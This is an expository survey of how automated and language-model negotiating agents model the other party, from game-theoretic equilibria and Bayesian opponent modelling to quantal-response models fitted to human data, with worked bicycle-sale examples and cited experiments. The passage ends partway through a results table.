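# Modelling strategic reasoning in AI agents that negotiate and allocate resources for people

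## What an agent has to know about the other side

Automated negotiation is the use of computer programs to bargain, bid or divide resources for people and organisations. Computer scientists were building such programs by the 1980s, including one to play the board game Diplomacy against people, and large companies now use them to agree contracts with suppliers. Some programs follow a few fixed rules for lowering a price. Others use large language models, which are trained on text and can read and write ordinary language. The other party limits how well any of these programs can do, and the program mostly cannot observe what that party wants or plans.

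Suppose a woman has a program sell her used bicycle. She is the principal, the person or organisation an agent works for, and the program is her agent. The counterpart is the party on the other side, such as a student who wants a bicycle or another program that shops for the student. The woman's instructions, such as to sell by Sunday and not give out her address, make up the agent's mandate, meaning its goals, limits and permissions.

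A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much a party wants it. For a woman selling a bicycle, the number may simply be the money she receives. The student buying it may also care about the date, and value a Saturday handover at $10 more than one the following Wednesday. Each of them also has a reservation value, which is the worst deal they would accept. If keeping the bicycle is worth $40 to the woman, she should refuse $39. If the student would pay at most $75 for a Wednesday handover, that is his reservation value for that day.

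Surplus is the gain from a deal over having no deal. At $60 on Wednesday, the woman gains $20 and the student $15, so they share a surplus of $35. A different price would divide the $35 differently without changing the total, and if they failed to agree, they would lose all of it. If Saturday suits the woman just as well, moving the handover to that day would give the student $10 more without making the woman worse off. Economists call a deal Pareto-efficient when no change is left that would make one person better off without making another worse off.

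The two do not tell each other everything because a student who admits to a limit of $75 can expect a demand for $75. His limit is private information, something one party knows and the other does not. Private information is also common in business. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studies a buyer and a seller who bargain over a quantity and a payment when only the buyer knows how strong the demand for the product is.

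An agent can also overlook its own side's limit. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between language-model agents in that setting. The instructions gave the formulas for profit, but 19.2 percent of negotiations among the weakest class of models still ended in a contract that lost money for one party, compared with none among the strongest class.

### One price, one chance

Suppose now that the bicycle agent may name a single price, which the buyer can take or leave. The bicycle is still worth $40 to the woman. The agent does not know the buyer's limit and treats every figure between $40 and $100 as equally likely. A price *p* in that range brings a gain of *p* − 40 if the buyer accepts, and the chance that his limit is at least *p* is (100 − *p*)/60. The expected gain is therefore

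(*p* − 40) × (100 − *p*) / 60.

A higher price widens the margin but lowers the chance of a sale. The product of the two is greatest halfway, at $70. The agent then sells half the time and makes $30 when it does, so it makes $15 on average.

But suppose the buyers in this town have less to spend, and their limits really lie between $40 and $80. At $70 only one buyer in four accepts, and the average gain drops to $7.50. An agent with the right estimate would have asked $60, sold to half the buyers and averaged $10. The mistake therefore costs the principal $2.50 on average. It costs the buyers $3.75, because their average gain is $1.25 at the higher price and would have been $5 at the lower one. The opposite mistake costs the principal less. An agent that asks $60 when limits run up to $100 averages $13.33, when it could have averaged $15.

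Even with a correct estimate, the seller gets only half of the available surplus. With limits spread between $40 and $100, that surplus averages $30, of which the seller gets $15 and the buyers $7.50. The remaining $7.50 is lost because people who valued the bicycle at more than $40 but less than $70 don't buy it. An agent that knew every buyer's exact limit could ask for that amount and average the full $30. Half of its extra $15 would come from sales that would not otherwise have happened, and half from buyers who would otherwise have paid less. Better knowledge of a counterpart can therefore create value or transfer it, and often does both.

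### What there is to model

The technical literature uses "opponent model" for whatever an agent relies on to predict the other side. "Counterpart model" is a better name, since the other side is often a partner as much as a rival. In the bicycle example, the counterpart model contained only a range for the buyer's limit, and the agent assumed that a buyer would accept any price below his limit. Real refusals can have other causes. Suppose the student turns down $70.

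The buyer may just not want the bicycle that much. If it is worth $65 to him, the agent has misjudged what he wants and needs to offer a lower price or another term he values, such as the Saturday handover.

The buyer may instead value the bicycle at $90 but refuse to pay $70 because he thinks the shop round the corner sells the same model for $60. If that shop closed last month, the agent can save the sale by telling him so, and doesn't need to offer a discount.

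A student with a limit of $75 who knows all about the shop may still refuse a price that gives him $5 and the seller $30, because it seems stingy. To predict this, an agent has to know how the other side makes decisions. Lin and Kraus, in *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate with Humans?*, a survey of programs that had negotiated with people, stress that people do not necessarily maximise their expected utility and do not follow the equilibrium strategies of game theory, in which each party's plan is the best reply to everyone else's. In the bicycle example, suppose again that limits run from $40 to $100, but that every buyer insists on gaining at least $10. An agent that knows the range of limits but not this habit asks $70 and expects to gain $15 on average, but gains only $10. The best price is now $65, which earns only about 42 cents more, so in this case not knowing the habit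 harms the agent's forecast more than its earnings.

Finally, the counterpart's response depends on what he thinks of the agent. A student who takes "final offer" for a bluff will wait for the next one. If he suspects that the agent is trying to work out his limit, he may refuse a price he likes so as to look poorer than he is. Knowing that he is dealing with a machine can also change his response. Lin and Kraus cite an experiment by Sanfey and colleagues with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or rejects the split, leaving both with nothing. People rejected unfair offers from other people significantly more often than those from a computer.

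Most of the difficulty is that the agent observes the same event in all of these cases, a "no" to $70, but the right next move differs each time. Lin and Kraus conclude that an agent needs two mechanisms that depend on each other: one that makes and judges offers while accounting for human psychology, and one that infers the counterpart's preferences and strategy from their behavior. They attribute the challenge of the decision-making mechanism to psychological and social factors rather than to computation.

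### Auctions, budgets, patrols and time slots

Allocation means deciding who gets how much of something limited. An agent that takes part in it needs the same knowledge as one that haggles, although textbooks often treat the two activities separately.

Suppose an agent bids in an auction for a principal who values the item at $100. Bids are secret, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. The agent believes the best rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere between $40 and $100. A bid of *b* gains 100 − *b* if it wins, and it wins with probability (*b* − 40)/60, so the expected gain has the same formula as in the bicycle example. The best bid is $70, with an expected gain of $15. If the best rival bid is actually between $60 and $100, a bid of $70 gains $7.50 on average, while $80 would have gained $10. A bidder who underestimates rivals and bids too little therefore loses $2.50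 on average, the same as the seller who overestimates her buyers and asks too much.

Other kinds of allocation don't have such a simple formula. Department heads who expect cuts ask for more than they need, so an agent that divides a shared budget has to estimate the padding in each request. An agent that schedules ranger patrols in a wildlife park has to consider which animals the poachers are after and how much of the rangers' routine they have already noticed. The stakes are lower in scheduling meetings, but a colleague who says she can only do Tuesday may just prefer it. Lin and Kraus list agreeing on a meeting time and haggling in the market as ordinary cases of negotiation.

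Purchasing departments switch between auctions and negotiation as circumstances change. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, a study of company practice up to 2023, the shipping company Maersk holds online auctions where enough suppliers compete. For inland transport, where volumes are too small to justify a full auction, it picks a supplier for the region in advance and lets a chatbot negotiate each deal. Where suppliers are few or their prices far apart, Maersk uses a method between the two, in which each supplier enters a price without seeing Maersk's target and gets back a green, amber or red light showing how competitive the bid is. Maersk reveals a little of its private information through the light, and the supplier does the same through its next bid.

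### Where such agents work in 2026

Supplier contracts are the most established use of AI negotiators. Liang and Xu report that Walmart has deployed language-model agents from the company Pactum across thousands of suppliers to handle "tail spend", the many small contracts that a large company cannot afford to negotiate one by one. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, these suppliers used to get standard terms with no discussion. Walmart's chatbot let them make counteroffers, and the company saved between 7 and 10 percent on average, while suppliers got earlier payment, better termination terms or a chance to sell more. Those figures come from an earlier version of the tool, which kept to trade-offs that Walmart's buyers had defined in advance. They are also weak evidence that the chatbot understood its suppliers well, since some of the savings may have come from asking for better terms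 where nobody had asked before.

Companies differ in how much they let the agent settle alone. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) reports that Walmart's system agrees replenishment terms for frequently bought, low-margin goods without human approval, while at Maersk a human expert approves the final agreement. *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026), in the trade publication PYMNTS, reports that the telephone company Vodafone also runs AI negotiators at scale, and that the terms these systems agree are binding.

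Agents for private individuals are newer. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots assistants to subscribers who pay $20 a month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects, and they compete with Meta's Muse and an assistant from the startup Instinct. Retailers have responded in different ways. Walmart announced "Agent Profiles" for its customers' assistants in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). According to KSL's *Walmart launches tools for AI agents to shop for customers*, a customer can authorise a particular agent, set a spending limit or insist on approving each purchase, and withdraw the permission at any time. Amazon has tried to limit outside shopping agents' access to its site.

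An agent that buys groceries at a posted price needs to know a good deal about the user but little about the shop. If it had to haggle, it would need to know more about the shop, and sharing the user's spending limit with the seller would become risky. Walmart's customers already share theirs, because they set the limit with Walmart itself. This does no harm at a fixed price, but in a negotiation it could reveal something close to the buyer's reservation value. Some agents already haggle for individuals. Liang and Xu mention FishBargain, which bargains for private sellers on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu, and Anthropic's trial Project Deal, in which AI agents traded for both buyers and sellers.

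Researchers hold five views on how an agent should deal with the other side. The agent can treat its counterpart as rational and work out its preferences, learn from data how people really decide, reason about the counterpart's own reasoning, or leave the task to a general language model. The fifth view is that designers should change the rules so that an agent gains nothing by guessing about the other side. Researchers disagree mainly about whether a better model of the counterpart brings a better deal, how well an agent knows its own principal, and who gains when some agents are better than others.

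## Treating the other side as rational, with preferences to be worked out

In economics, a party is rational if it always picks the move that serves it best, given what it wants and what it expects others to do. An agent that assumes its counterpart is rational has much less to find out. For the student who wants the bicycle, it needs to know his limit, how much he values a Saturday handover and how much he minds waiting. It can then calculate how he will act without asking whether he is stubborn or easily offended.

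This view has several advantages. It requires no data on human quirks, so an agent can use it in a market where nobody has yet recorded a negotiation. The designer has to write every assumption down as a formula, so when a forecast fails, somebody can check which assumption was wrong. The calculation also gives a benchmark. A woman whose agent sells her bicycle for $58 can't tell whether it did well until someone works out what price good bargaining on both sides would have brought. More and more counterparts are also programs instructed to maximise profit, and these may fit the assumption of rationality better than people do.

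The calculation is a search for an equilibrium. *Resolving crises through automated bilateral negotiations* (Kraus, Hoz-Weiss and colleagues, 2008) defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of strategies, one for each party, such that no party could reach an outcome it prefers by changing only its own strategy. A strategy is a complete plan, with a move for every possible history of the negotiation. Suppose the student, whose limit is $75, plans to refuse any price above $45, and the seller's agent plans to ask exactly $45. Neither can gain by changing plans alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium.

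This equilibrium is odd, though, because the student's plan contains a threat he would not want to carry out. If the agent asked $60 and the student had no further chance to bargain, he would gain $15 by accepting. A subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such empty threats. It requires the plans to be best responses to each other from every point in the negotiation onward, whatever has happened before. When the negotiation has a deadline, an agent can find such plans by starting from the last possible move and working backward.

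### What impatience costs

Bargaining often has no fixed last move. In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein solved the case in which two parties can alternate offers for as long as they like and each loses something by waiting. A deal delayed by one round keeps a fraction *d*₁ of its value for the first party and *d*₂ for the second. If *d*₁ is 0.9, a dollar in the next round is worth 90 cents now to the first party. A more patient party has a higher *d*.

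Let *x* be the share of the surplus that the seller's agent gets when it is the one to propose, and *y* the share that the buyer gets when he proposes. The agent has to offer the buyer only as much as waiting is worth to him. If he refuses, he can get *y* in the next round, which is worth *d*₂*y* to him today, so the agent keeps

*x* = 1 − *d*₂*y*.

In his own turn the buyer makes the same calculation about the agent, which gives

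*y* = 1 − *d*₁*x*.

Putting the second equation into the first yields *x* = 1 − *d*₂ + *d*₁*d*₂*x*, and therefore

*x* = (1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

Rubinstein proved that this is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium. The first proposer asks for *x*, and the other side accepts at once.

The bicycle is worth $40 to the seller and $75 to the student, so they have $35 to divide. If both have a patience of 0.9, the seller's agent gets 0.1/0.19 of that, or about 53 percent, and the price is $58.42. If the student's patience is only 0.8, the seller's share rises to 0.2/0.28, or about 71 percent, and the price is $65. If the agent wrongly assumes that this less patient student has a patience of 0.9, it asks $58.42, which is $6.58 less than the student would have paid.

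The opposite mistake is cheaper. If the agent asks $65 of a student who is in fact patient, he refuses and, one round later, offers the seller 47 percent of the surplus. An agent that learns from the refusal and accepts gets the equivalent of $14.92 today, $3.50 less than it could have had. Asking too much was the more expensive error with a single take-it-or-leave-it price, because a refusal ended the sale, but here a refusal only delays it by one round.

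Faster bargaining makes errors in estimating patience matter more. Two programs that swap offers quickly lose almost nothing per round. If each loses 1 percent per round, they split the surplus almost evenly, with 50.3 percent going to the first proposer. But if the buyer loses 2 percent instead, the seller gets 67 percent. An agent would have trouble detecting such a small difference in patience from a handful of offers.

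### When each side has something to hide

In Rubinstein's model, the parties know each other's limits and patience, but in most real negotiations these are private. For such cases game theorists use perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which specifies each party's beliefs as well as its plan. Each party assigns a probability to everything it cannot observe and revises these probabilities correctly as offers come in, assuming the others are following their own plans. Its plan must be the best response given those probabilities at every point in the negotiation.

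That last requirement is demanding, because a counterpart knows that the agent is drawing conclusions from his offers. Suppose the agent asks $80 this week and takes a refusal as proof of a low limit, so it will drop its price to $60 next week. A student with a limit of $90 who foresees this would gain $30 by buying then. If his patience is 0.8, that gain is worth $24 to him today, so he will refuse any price above $66 this week. The agent then mistakes him for a buyer with a low limit, when he refused because of its own pricing plan. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the agent already allows for buyers who hold out in this way.

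The definition doesn't specify what the agent should believe if the student makes an offer that no kind of buyer would make in the equilibrium. The agent gave that offer a probability of zero, and the rules of probability don't determine what to believe after such an event. Theorists have to choose the belief by some further argument, and different choices can support quite different outcomes.

Builders of working agents mostly avoid the problem. *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2015), a survey of two decades of research, notes that agents in game-theoretic models do not usually learn about their counterpart. They derive their strategy by analysis, which is possible because the models assume perfect rationality. The agents in the survey assume only that the counterpart pursues its own interests in some fairly regular way,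 and they estimate the rest from its offers.

### Reading wishes from offers

Although the methods vary a lot, Baarslag and colleagues found that agents try to learn only four things about a counterpart: which offers it will accept, its deadline, its preferences among the possible deals, and how it will bid next. The oldest and most popular method for estimating the limit of what a counterpart will accept goes back to Zeng and Sycara in the late 1990s. The agent lists several possible limits, assigns each a probability, and revises these after every offer.

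Suppose the bicycle agent considers limits of $60, $75 and $90 and begins by treating them as equally likely. The student opens with $50. Earlier sales have taught the agent that half of the buyers with a limit of $60 open at about that figure, compared with 30 percent of those with a limit of $75 and 10 percent of those with a limit of $90. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the chance of the evidence if that hypothesis is true, and then divides by the total, so that the results add up to one. For the lowest limit this gives

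(⅓ × 0.5) / (⅓ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 0.3 + ⅓ × 0.1) = 0.56.

The probabilities of the other two limits become 0.33 and 0.11. The agent's estimate, the average of the three limits weighted by their probabilities, drops from $75 to about $68. Now suppose the student raises his offer to $62. A rational buyer never offers more than his limit, so the agent can rule out a limit of $60. If the other two kinds of buyer are equally likely to offer $62, their probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25, and the estimate rises to about $79.

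The update is accurate only if the percentages in it are, and those came from earlier sales. An agent can derive an equilibrium without any data, but to infer a buyer's limit from offers, it needs either records of past negotiations or a guess about how each kind of buyer bids. A bad guess will still produce an estimate that looks certain.

Some agents make that guess by assuming that the counterpart concedes along a known curve. In a widely used family of bidding rules, a party opens with an ambitious offer and, after a fraction *t* of the time has passed, has moved a fraction *t*^(1/*e*) of the way to its limit, where *e* sets the pace. If the student opens at $45 and has a limit of $75, then halfway to the deadline he offers $60 when *e* is 1 and about $66 when it is 2. When *e* is 0.2, he has barely reached $46 and will make nearly all of his concessions near the end. An agent that knows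 the deadline can estimate both the pace and the limit by fitting the curve to the offers it has seen.

Early on, several curves fit about equally well. A buyer who has gone from $45 to $51 in the first fifth of the time may be moving steadily toward $75, or moving quickly toward $60 and about to slow down. Baarslag and colleagues point out that the methods for estimating limits and deadlines handle only a single issue, usually price, and depend on strong assumptions about how the counterpart bids.

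When a deal covers several issues, the agent has to learn how much each one matters. A common simplification gives every issue a weight and adds up the results:

*u* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ,

where *u* is the counterpart's utility, *v* is how well a deal suits it on one issue, and the weights *w* add up to one. The simplest way to estimate the weights is to count. If the student has asked for Saturday in nine of his ten offers and has changed the price in every one of them, the agent concludes that the day matters a lot to him and the price less. Baarslag and colleagues report that this method was among the most popular in the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a tournament for negotiation programs, because it stays fast even when the number of possible deals is very large.

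Counting how often each term changes can mislead. A buyer can move the price a dollar at a time but has only seven days of the week to choose from, so the price may change more often even if it is almost all he cares about. The method also needs many offers, and two people may make only about ten in a whole negotiation, whereas programs may exchange thousands in under a minute.

Bayesian updating can also handle several issues, but this takes a lot of computation. Hindriks and Tykhonov's method, which Baarslag and colleagues describe, has the agent list every possible ranking of the issues together with the possible shapes of each issue's value, meaning the ways it could rise or fall. The agent then checks which combinations fit a counterpart that gradually lowers its demands. With ten issues there are 3,628,800 rankings, and if each issue's value can take just three shapes, there are more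 than 200 billion combinations. Faster computers don't help much with such rapid growth, so Hindriks and Tykhonov also made a version that learns the weights and the shapes separately, which several competition entrants used. In principle this version loses some accuracy, but it is fast enough for contracts of realistic size.

Researchers score these models on accuracy or performance. Accuracy measures compare the estimate with the truth, which the experimenter knows. If the student's real weights are 0.5 for price, 0.3 for the day and 0.2 for getting a lock with the bicycle, an estimate of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25 gets every weight wrong but ranks the issues correctly. That is enough for an agent that only needs to know which issue not to press, but not for working out how many dollars a Saturday is worth to the student. Performance measures record what the agent gains by using the model, or how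 soon it reaches a deal. Baarslag and colleagues could not determine which method is best on either measure, because most researchers had tested their own model in their own setting against their own baseline.

### A quarrel over turbot

Kraus and colleagues' agent is a good test of the equilibrium approach because it had nothing to infer in their experiment. They based the experiment on a real dispute. In March 1995, a Canadian patrol vessel fired on and captured the Estai, a Spanish trawler that Canada accused of illegally fishing turbot. In the simulation, "Canada" and "Spain" negotiate the total catch for the season, which can range from 1 to 54 tons. They can also agree on how many Spanish ships Canada will pay to remove, how much Spain will cut its fleet's pollution, and whether either side will impose trade sanctions. Either side may break off the talks and use force. If the deadline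 passes without a deal, the status quo remains.

Both negotiators can see a table of points that gives the value of every outcome to each country. Each ton of catch, for example, lowers Canada's score by 5 points and raises Spain's by 10. The agent could compute the subgame-perfect equilibrium quickly, but when it kept strictly to its equilibrium strategy in the first trials, the people on the other side became frustrated and the talks often ended with no agreement.

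Kraus and colleagues kept the equilibrium as a foundation but made the agent more accommodating. In the strict analysis, only the agreed catch was enforceable, so a rational Spain would promise to cut its pollution and then not do so, because cutting it costs points. The new agent assumed that people keep their promises, so such trades could be negotiated again. It opened by demanding more than it hoped to get, to leave room for bargaining, and its owner could let it accept deals slightly below its target. It also watched for threatening messages. If it concluded that the other side was about to break off the talks, it did so first when that was better than waiting.

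Students at Bar-Ilan University in Israel then played 15 negotiations among themselves and 30 against the agent. In the talks that ended in agreement, Spain averaged 723 points when students played it against other students and 845 when the agent played it. As Canada, the agent averaged 607, about the same as the students' 612. The two sides' combined score averaged 1,336 when both were people and about 1,440 when one was the agent, partly because the agent's deals always had Canada pay to remove the full 20 ships. In 48 further negotiations at the University of Maryland, with the countries renamed Thule and Ultima, the agent played Spain again and averaged 848 in the agreements it reached.

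Most of the gain went to whoever was playing Spain, even when that was the student. Students in that role averaged 827 points against the agent, 104 more than against each other. This is partly because the agent, playing Canada, agreed to an average catch of 31.2 tons, although students playing Spain had accepted 23.6 tons from other students. At 5 points a ton, the agent gave up 38 points. Kraus and colleagues acknowledge that it could have done better here, since people agreed to terms that a rational Spain would have turned down. An agent that treats its counterpart as rational may therefore concede more than it needs to, because it expects the other side to hold out for better terms.

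The experiment supports combining equilibrium analysis with allowances for how people behave. It can't show how much the analysis contributed, because none of the students faced an agent with only the allowances. The failed first trials show that full information and a quick calculation are not enough when the other side isn't following the same theory.

### Chips of four colors

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that players are rational but not that they play an equilibrium. In its game, three players each start with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, while each player has a different, private value for every other color, between 10 cents and a dollar. Over nine turns, the players alternate in proposing to trade some chips of one color for some of another. The other two decide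 simultaneously whether to accept, and if both do, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade. The game has versions with two, three and four colors, and the number of trades worth considering at the start grows from about 37 with two colors to about 251 with four.

Qian and colleagues recruited 216 people in the United States and paid them according to what they gained. They then repeated the same games, from the same starting positions, with 2024 language models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) given simple instructions, and with Bayesian agents written specially for this game. In each game, all three players were of the same kind.

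The Bayesian agent assumes that other players are rational but short-sighted. It expects them to accept any trade that leaves them immediately better off, without considering whether a better offer might come later. Suppose it offers three green chips, worth $1.50 in total, for two red ones. A player gains by accepting if a red chip is worth less than 75 cents to her. If every value from 10 cents to a dollar is equally likely, the chance that she gains is 72 percent. If she refuses, the agent rules out all values below 75 cents and spreads the probability over the rest, which raises its best guess for her red chips from 55 to about 88 cents each. If she accepts, it rules out the higher values instead. The players also learn from each other's proposals, since nobody using this strategy offers a trade that would lose them money.

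On its turn, the agent proposes the trade with the largest expected gain, as with the price of the bicycle, but here its belief about the other side's preferences becomes more precise after every turn.

For each starting position, Qian and colleagues computed the largest total gain that trade could have produced without leaving any player worse off, if someone had known all the values. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no rules of trade can guarantee this maximum when the values are private, so even excellent players should fall short of it. The table gives the average share of this maximum that each kind of player reached.

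| Players | Two colors | Three colors | Four colors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

With two colors, the Bayesian agents' lead over people could be due to chance, but with three and four colors it is too large for that. People did somewhat worse as the game became more complicated, while the Bayesian agents' performance hardly changed.

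The Bayesian agents did well by asking for a lot. In the three-color game, an accepted proposal earned a Bayesian proposer $3.17 on average, compared with $1.21 for a person and $0.44 for GPT-4o. Qian and colleagues report that other players often refused the Bayesian agents' proposals and seldom refused those of the language models, but give no rates. GPT-4o reached agreement easily, but in its accepted trades it gave about 1.8 chips for each one it received. A refusal used up a Bayesian agent's turn, but it also let everyone learn something about the values of the players who had refused.

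The Bayesian agents had the advantage of playing only against copies of themselves, which accepted any trade that left them slightly better off, so their model of the other side was correct by construction. Qian and colleagues suspect that such demanding offers might fail in real negotiations, especially between parties who have to deal with each other again. The agents can also be exploited, because a player who knew they would accept any gain could keep nearly all of the surplus. The study does show that agents can achieve a lot by simply assuming self-interest when that assumption holds, even without an equilibrium.

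### Too many equilibria, and buyers who mind about fairness

Rubinstein's game is unusual in having a single solution. Suppose instead that both sides simultaneously name the share of the $35 they want, and get it only if the two shares total no more than $35. Every division of the full $35 is then an equilibrium. If the seller's agent claims 60 percent, expecting a 60–40 split, and the buyer's agent claims 50 percent, expecting an even one, the claims total 110 percent and both sides get nothing, even though each claim is part of some equilibrium. A retailer and a supplier who renegotiate every year have a similar problem. If both are patient, threats about future years can sustain almost any division that leaves both better off than no deal.

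A defender of the view can answer that custom often settles the matter, and that an even split is an obvious thing to agree on. A better defence may be that an agent does not need an equilibrium at all.

The agent needs a best response to what this particular counterpart will probably do, and the Bayesian chip traders did well on that basis. But the agent's success then depends on how well it predicts the counterpart's behavior, and assuming that the counterpart is rational is no longer enough to make that prediction.

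People who refuse profitable offers are a harder problem. The student who turns down $70 because the split seems stingy gives up a $5 gain. Qian and colleagues found signs of the same concern in their game. People's proposals clustered around trading one chip for one chip, a ratio with no special merit when the colors differ in value. In the survey afterward, many people gave fairness and cooperation as reasons, although they had nothing to gain from a good reputation.

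The usual reply is to let the utility function include more than a person's own gain. Suppose the student values his own gain but subtracts a quarter of any amount by which the seller gains more than he does. At $70 the seller gains $25 more than he does, so the deal is worth $5 − $6.25 = −$1.25 to him, and he refuses. At $65 it is worth $10 − $3.75 = $6.25, and he accepts. The highest price he will accept is $69.17. He is rational in this wider sense, and an agent that knows his utility function can predict him as before.

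But an agent that hears "no" to $70 and "yes" to $69 cannot tell this student from one who has a limit of $69 and does not care what the seller makes. The two behave differently only when circumstances change. If the student learns that the bicycle is worth $60 to the seller rather than $40, he will pay up to $72.50, because the sale now puts her less far ahead of him. The other student still stops at $69. The assumption of rationality does not determine the figure of a quarter, or even imply that people weigh fairness in this way. An agent can learn that only from a record of what people have accepted and refused.

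## Learning from data how people really decide

Researchers who fit models to records of human play note that people depart from game theory in regular ways, which an agent can learn and use. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) summarises the evidence. People turn down unfair deals, give up money to return a favor, and cooperate more in repeated games than the one-shot equilibrium predicts. In rock-paper-scissors, where the equilibrium is to choose at random, they tend to repeat a winning move and switch after losing. An agent that plays at random wins a third of the rounds on average against anybody, but one that plays paper after its opponent wins with rock can do better as long as the habit lasts.

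The same reasoning applies to bargaining if people's sense of fairness, their errors and their mistaken beliefs follow some pattern.

### Allowing for errors

The usual way to build errors into a forecast is the logit choice rule. Suppose a person has several options, and option *i* is worth *u*ᵢ to her. The rule gives the chance that she picks it as

P(*i*) = e^(λ*u*ᵢ) / (e^(λ*u*₁) + … + e^(λ*u*ₙ)),

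where e is about 2.718 and λ (lambda) measures how closely her choices follow her interests. If λ is zero, she picks at random. If λ is very large, she almost always picks the best option. In between, she picks better options more often but not always, and she makes cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones.

If the student who would pay up to $75 for the bicycle doesn't care what the seller makes, gains nothing by refusing, and has a λ of 0.2 per dollar, he accepts a price of $65 with a probability of 88 percent and $70 with a probability of 73 percent. He also mistakenly accepts $80 about 27 percent of the time. An agent that assumes he is perfectly rational asks $74 and expects to gain $34 for its principal. But he accepts $74 only 55 percent of the time, so the agent gains $18.69 on average. The best price is about $67.50, which gains nearly $22.50 on average. The agent has to leave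 some room below the buyer's limit because a buyer who gains almost nothing from a deal is almost as likely to refuse it as to take it.

The agent can estimate λ from records. If 73 out of 100 such students accept a $5 gain, a λ of about 0.2 makes that record more probable than any other value would. This method, called maximum likelihood, also works when the choice has hundreds of options and the model has several unknowns.

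The logit rule describes one person's response to a known set of options. In a game, the value of each option depends on what the others do, and they make errors too. In a quantal response equilibrium, which McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995, each person's choice probabilities are a logit response to everyone else's. Suppose a guard can watch one of two doors, with $20 behind the first and $10 behind the second, and a thief takes whatever is behind the door he tries if the guard is at the other one. In the Nash equilibrium, the guard watches the $20 door two-thirds of the time, and the thief tries it one-third of the time. If both have a λ of 0.1 per dollar, the guard watches it 64 percent of the time and the thief tries it 52 percent of the time. Because of his errors, the guard watches the $20 door slightly too little, so the thief does better on average by trying it, but the thief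 also makes errors and often tries the other door.

As λ grows, these figures approach the Nash equilibrium. *A Quantal Response Analysis of Defender-Attacker Sequential Security Games* (2024) notes the same limit for a game in which a defender invests in protecting several sites and an attacker then chooses one. Quantal response therefore generalises the rational model by adding one parameter, λ, which is estimated from data.

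### What a proposer wants and what she believes

Errors are easier to handle than beliefs. If a seller offers her bicycle for much less than the buyer would pay, she may be generous, or she may wrongly think that he would refuse a higher price. The difference matters to an agent that bargains with her, because news about what other buyers pay could change a mistaken belief but would have less effect on a generous person.

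Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans' Preferences and their Beliefs about Others' Preferences*, built a model to separate the two explanations. They used Colored Trails, a computer game used in many negotiation studies at Harvard and elsewhere. Each player has some colored chips and a piece on a four-by-four board of colored squares. To move onto a square, a player gives up a chip of the same color. She gets 100 points for reaching the goal square, or loses 25 for each square she falls short, and gets 10 for each chip she has left.

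One player, the proposer, offers to swap chips with another, the responder. A third player may also make the responder an offer, and the responder can accept one offer or neither. The proposer knows which chips the responder has but not which chips the third player has. The proposer can choose from about 40 to 400 proposals, depending on the chips.

In Ficici and Pfeffer's example, the proposer has four chips and stands one square from the goal, but lacks the blue chip she needs to enter it. Without a trade, she would score 40 − 25 = 15 points. The responder also has four chips, including a blue one, but is stuck two squares away, so he would score 40 − 50 = −10. She offers him a chip that lets him move one square closer, in exchange for the blue one. If he agrees, she reaches the goal with three chips left and scores 130, a gain of 115. He ends one square away with three chips left and scores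 5, a gain of 15.

The model calculates the proposer's choice in four steps. First, it gives her own utility for a trade as

*U* = *w*₁ × (her gain) + *w*₂ × (his gain).

A selfish proposer has a *w*₂ of zero, and a generous one has a positive *w*₂. The second step gives the utility that she believes the responder gets, with separate weights:

*V* = *v*₁ × (his gain) + *v*₂ × (her gain).

If she thinks that he resents her doing well, *v*₂ is negative. The third step applies the logit rule to turn this belief into a chance that he accepts,

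P = e^*V* / (e^*V* + 1 + e^*z*),

where the 1 stands for refusing everything and *z* is how good she imagines the outside offer to be. There is no separate λ because the weights already include it. Finally, the trade's expected utility to her is *U* × P, and a second logit rule gives the chance that she chooses this trade from all those available. The model also allows for several types of proposer, each of whom may expect several types of responder.

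Suppose, using made-up weights, that the proposer is entirely selfish, with a *w*₁ of 1, and believes that *v*₁ is 0.1, *v*₂ is −0.01 and *z* is 0. If she offers +115 for herself and +15 for him, the offer has a *V* of 0.35 and a 41 percent chance of success, so she expects about 48 points from it. If she adds a spare chip, worth 10 points to either player, the offer becomes +105 and +25. Its chance of success rises to 68 percent and she expects about 71 points, so she makes the more generous offer out of self-interest. If she were certain that he would accept either trade, she would prefer the second only if she valued his points more than her own.

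The data can separate these two proposers because preferences and beliefs affect different offers. When an offer is so good that the responder will almost certainly accept, offering him slightly more hardly changes the chance of success, so her choices depend only on *w*. When his answer is in doubt, the rate at which the chance rises with his gain reveals *v* and *z*. Ficici and Pfeffer proved that no two sets of weights for one type of proposer give the same expected utilities across all possible offers. But real people make only some of those offers, so several sets of weights may still fit an experiment's data about equally well. The model also has no term for caution, and Ficici and Pfeffer acknowledge that a proposer might be generous just because she dislikes risking a refusal.

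### Wrong beliefs that cost more than none

To test the model, Ficici and Pfeffer had 69 people aged 18 to 58 play 15 rounds each, anonymously matched with someone new every round. They paid players a cent per point and collected 536 decisions by proposers. They then fitted several versions of the model to part of the data and measured how well each predicted the rest. The error in the table is the average negative logarithm of the probability a version assigned to the offer a person made, so lower is better. The last column converts this error into a typical probability.

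| What the model assumes about the proposer | Prediction error | Probability given to the actual offer |
|---|---|---|
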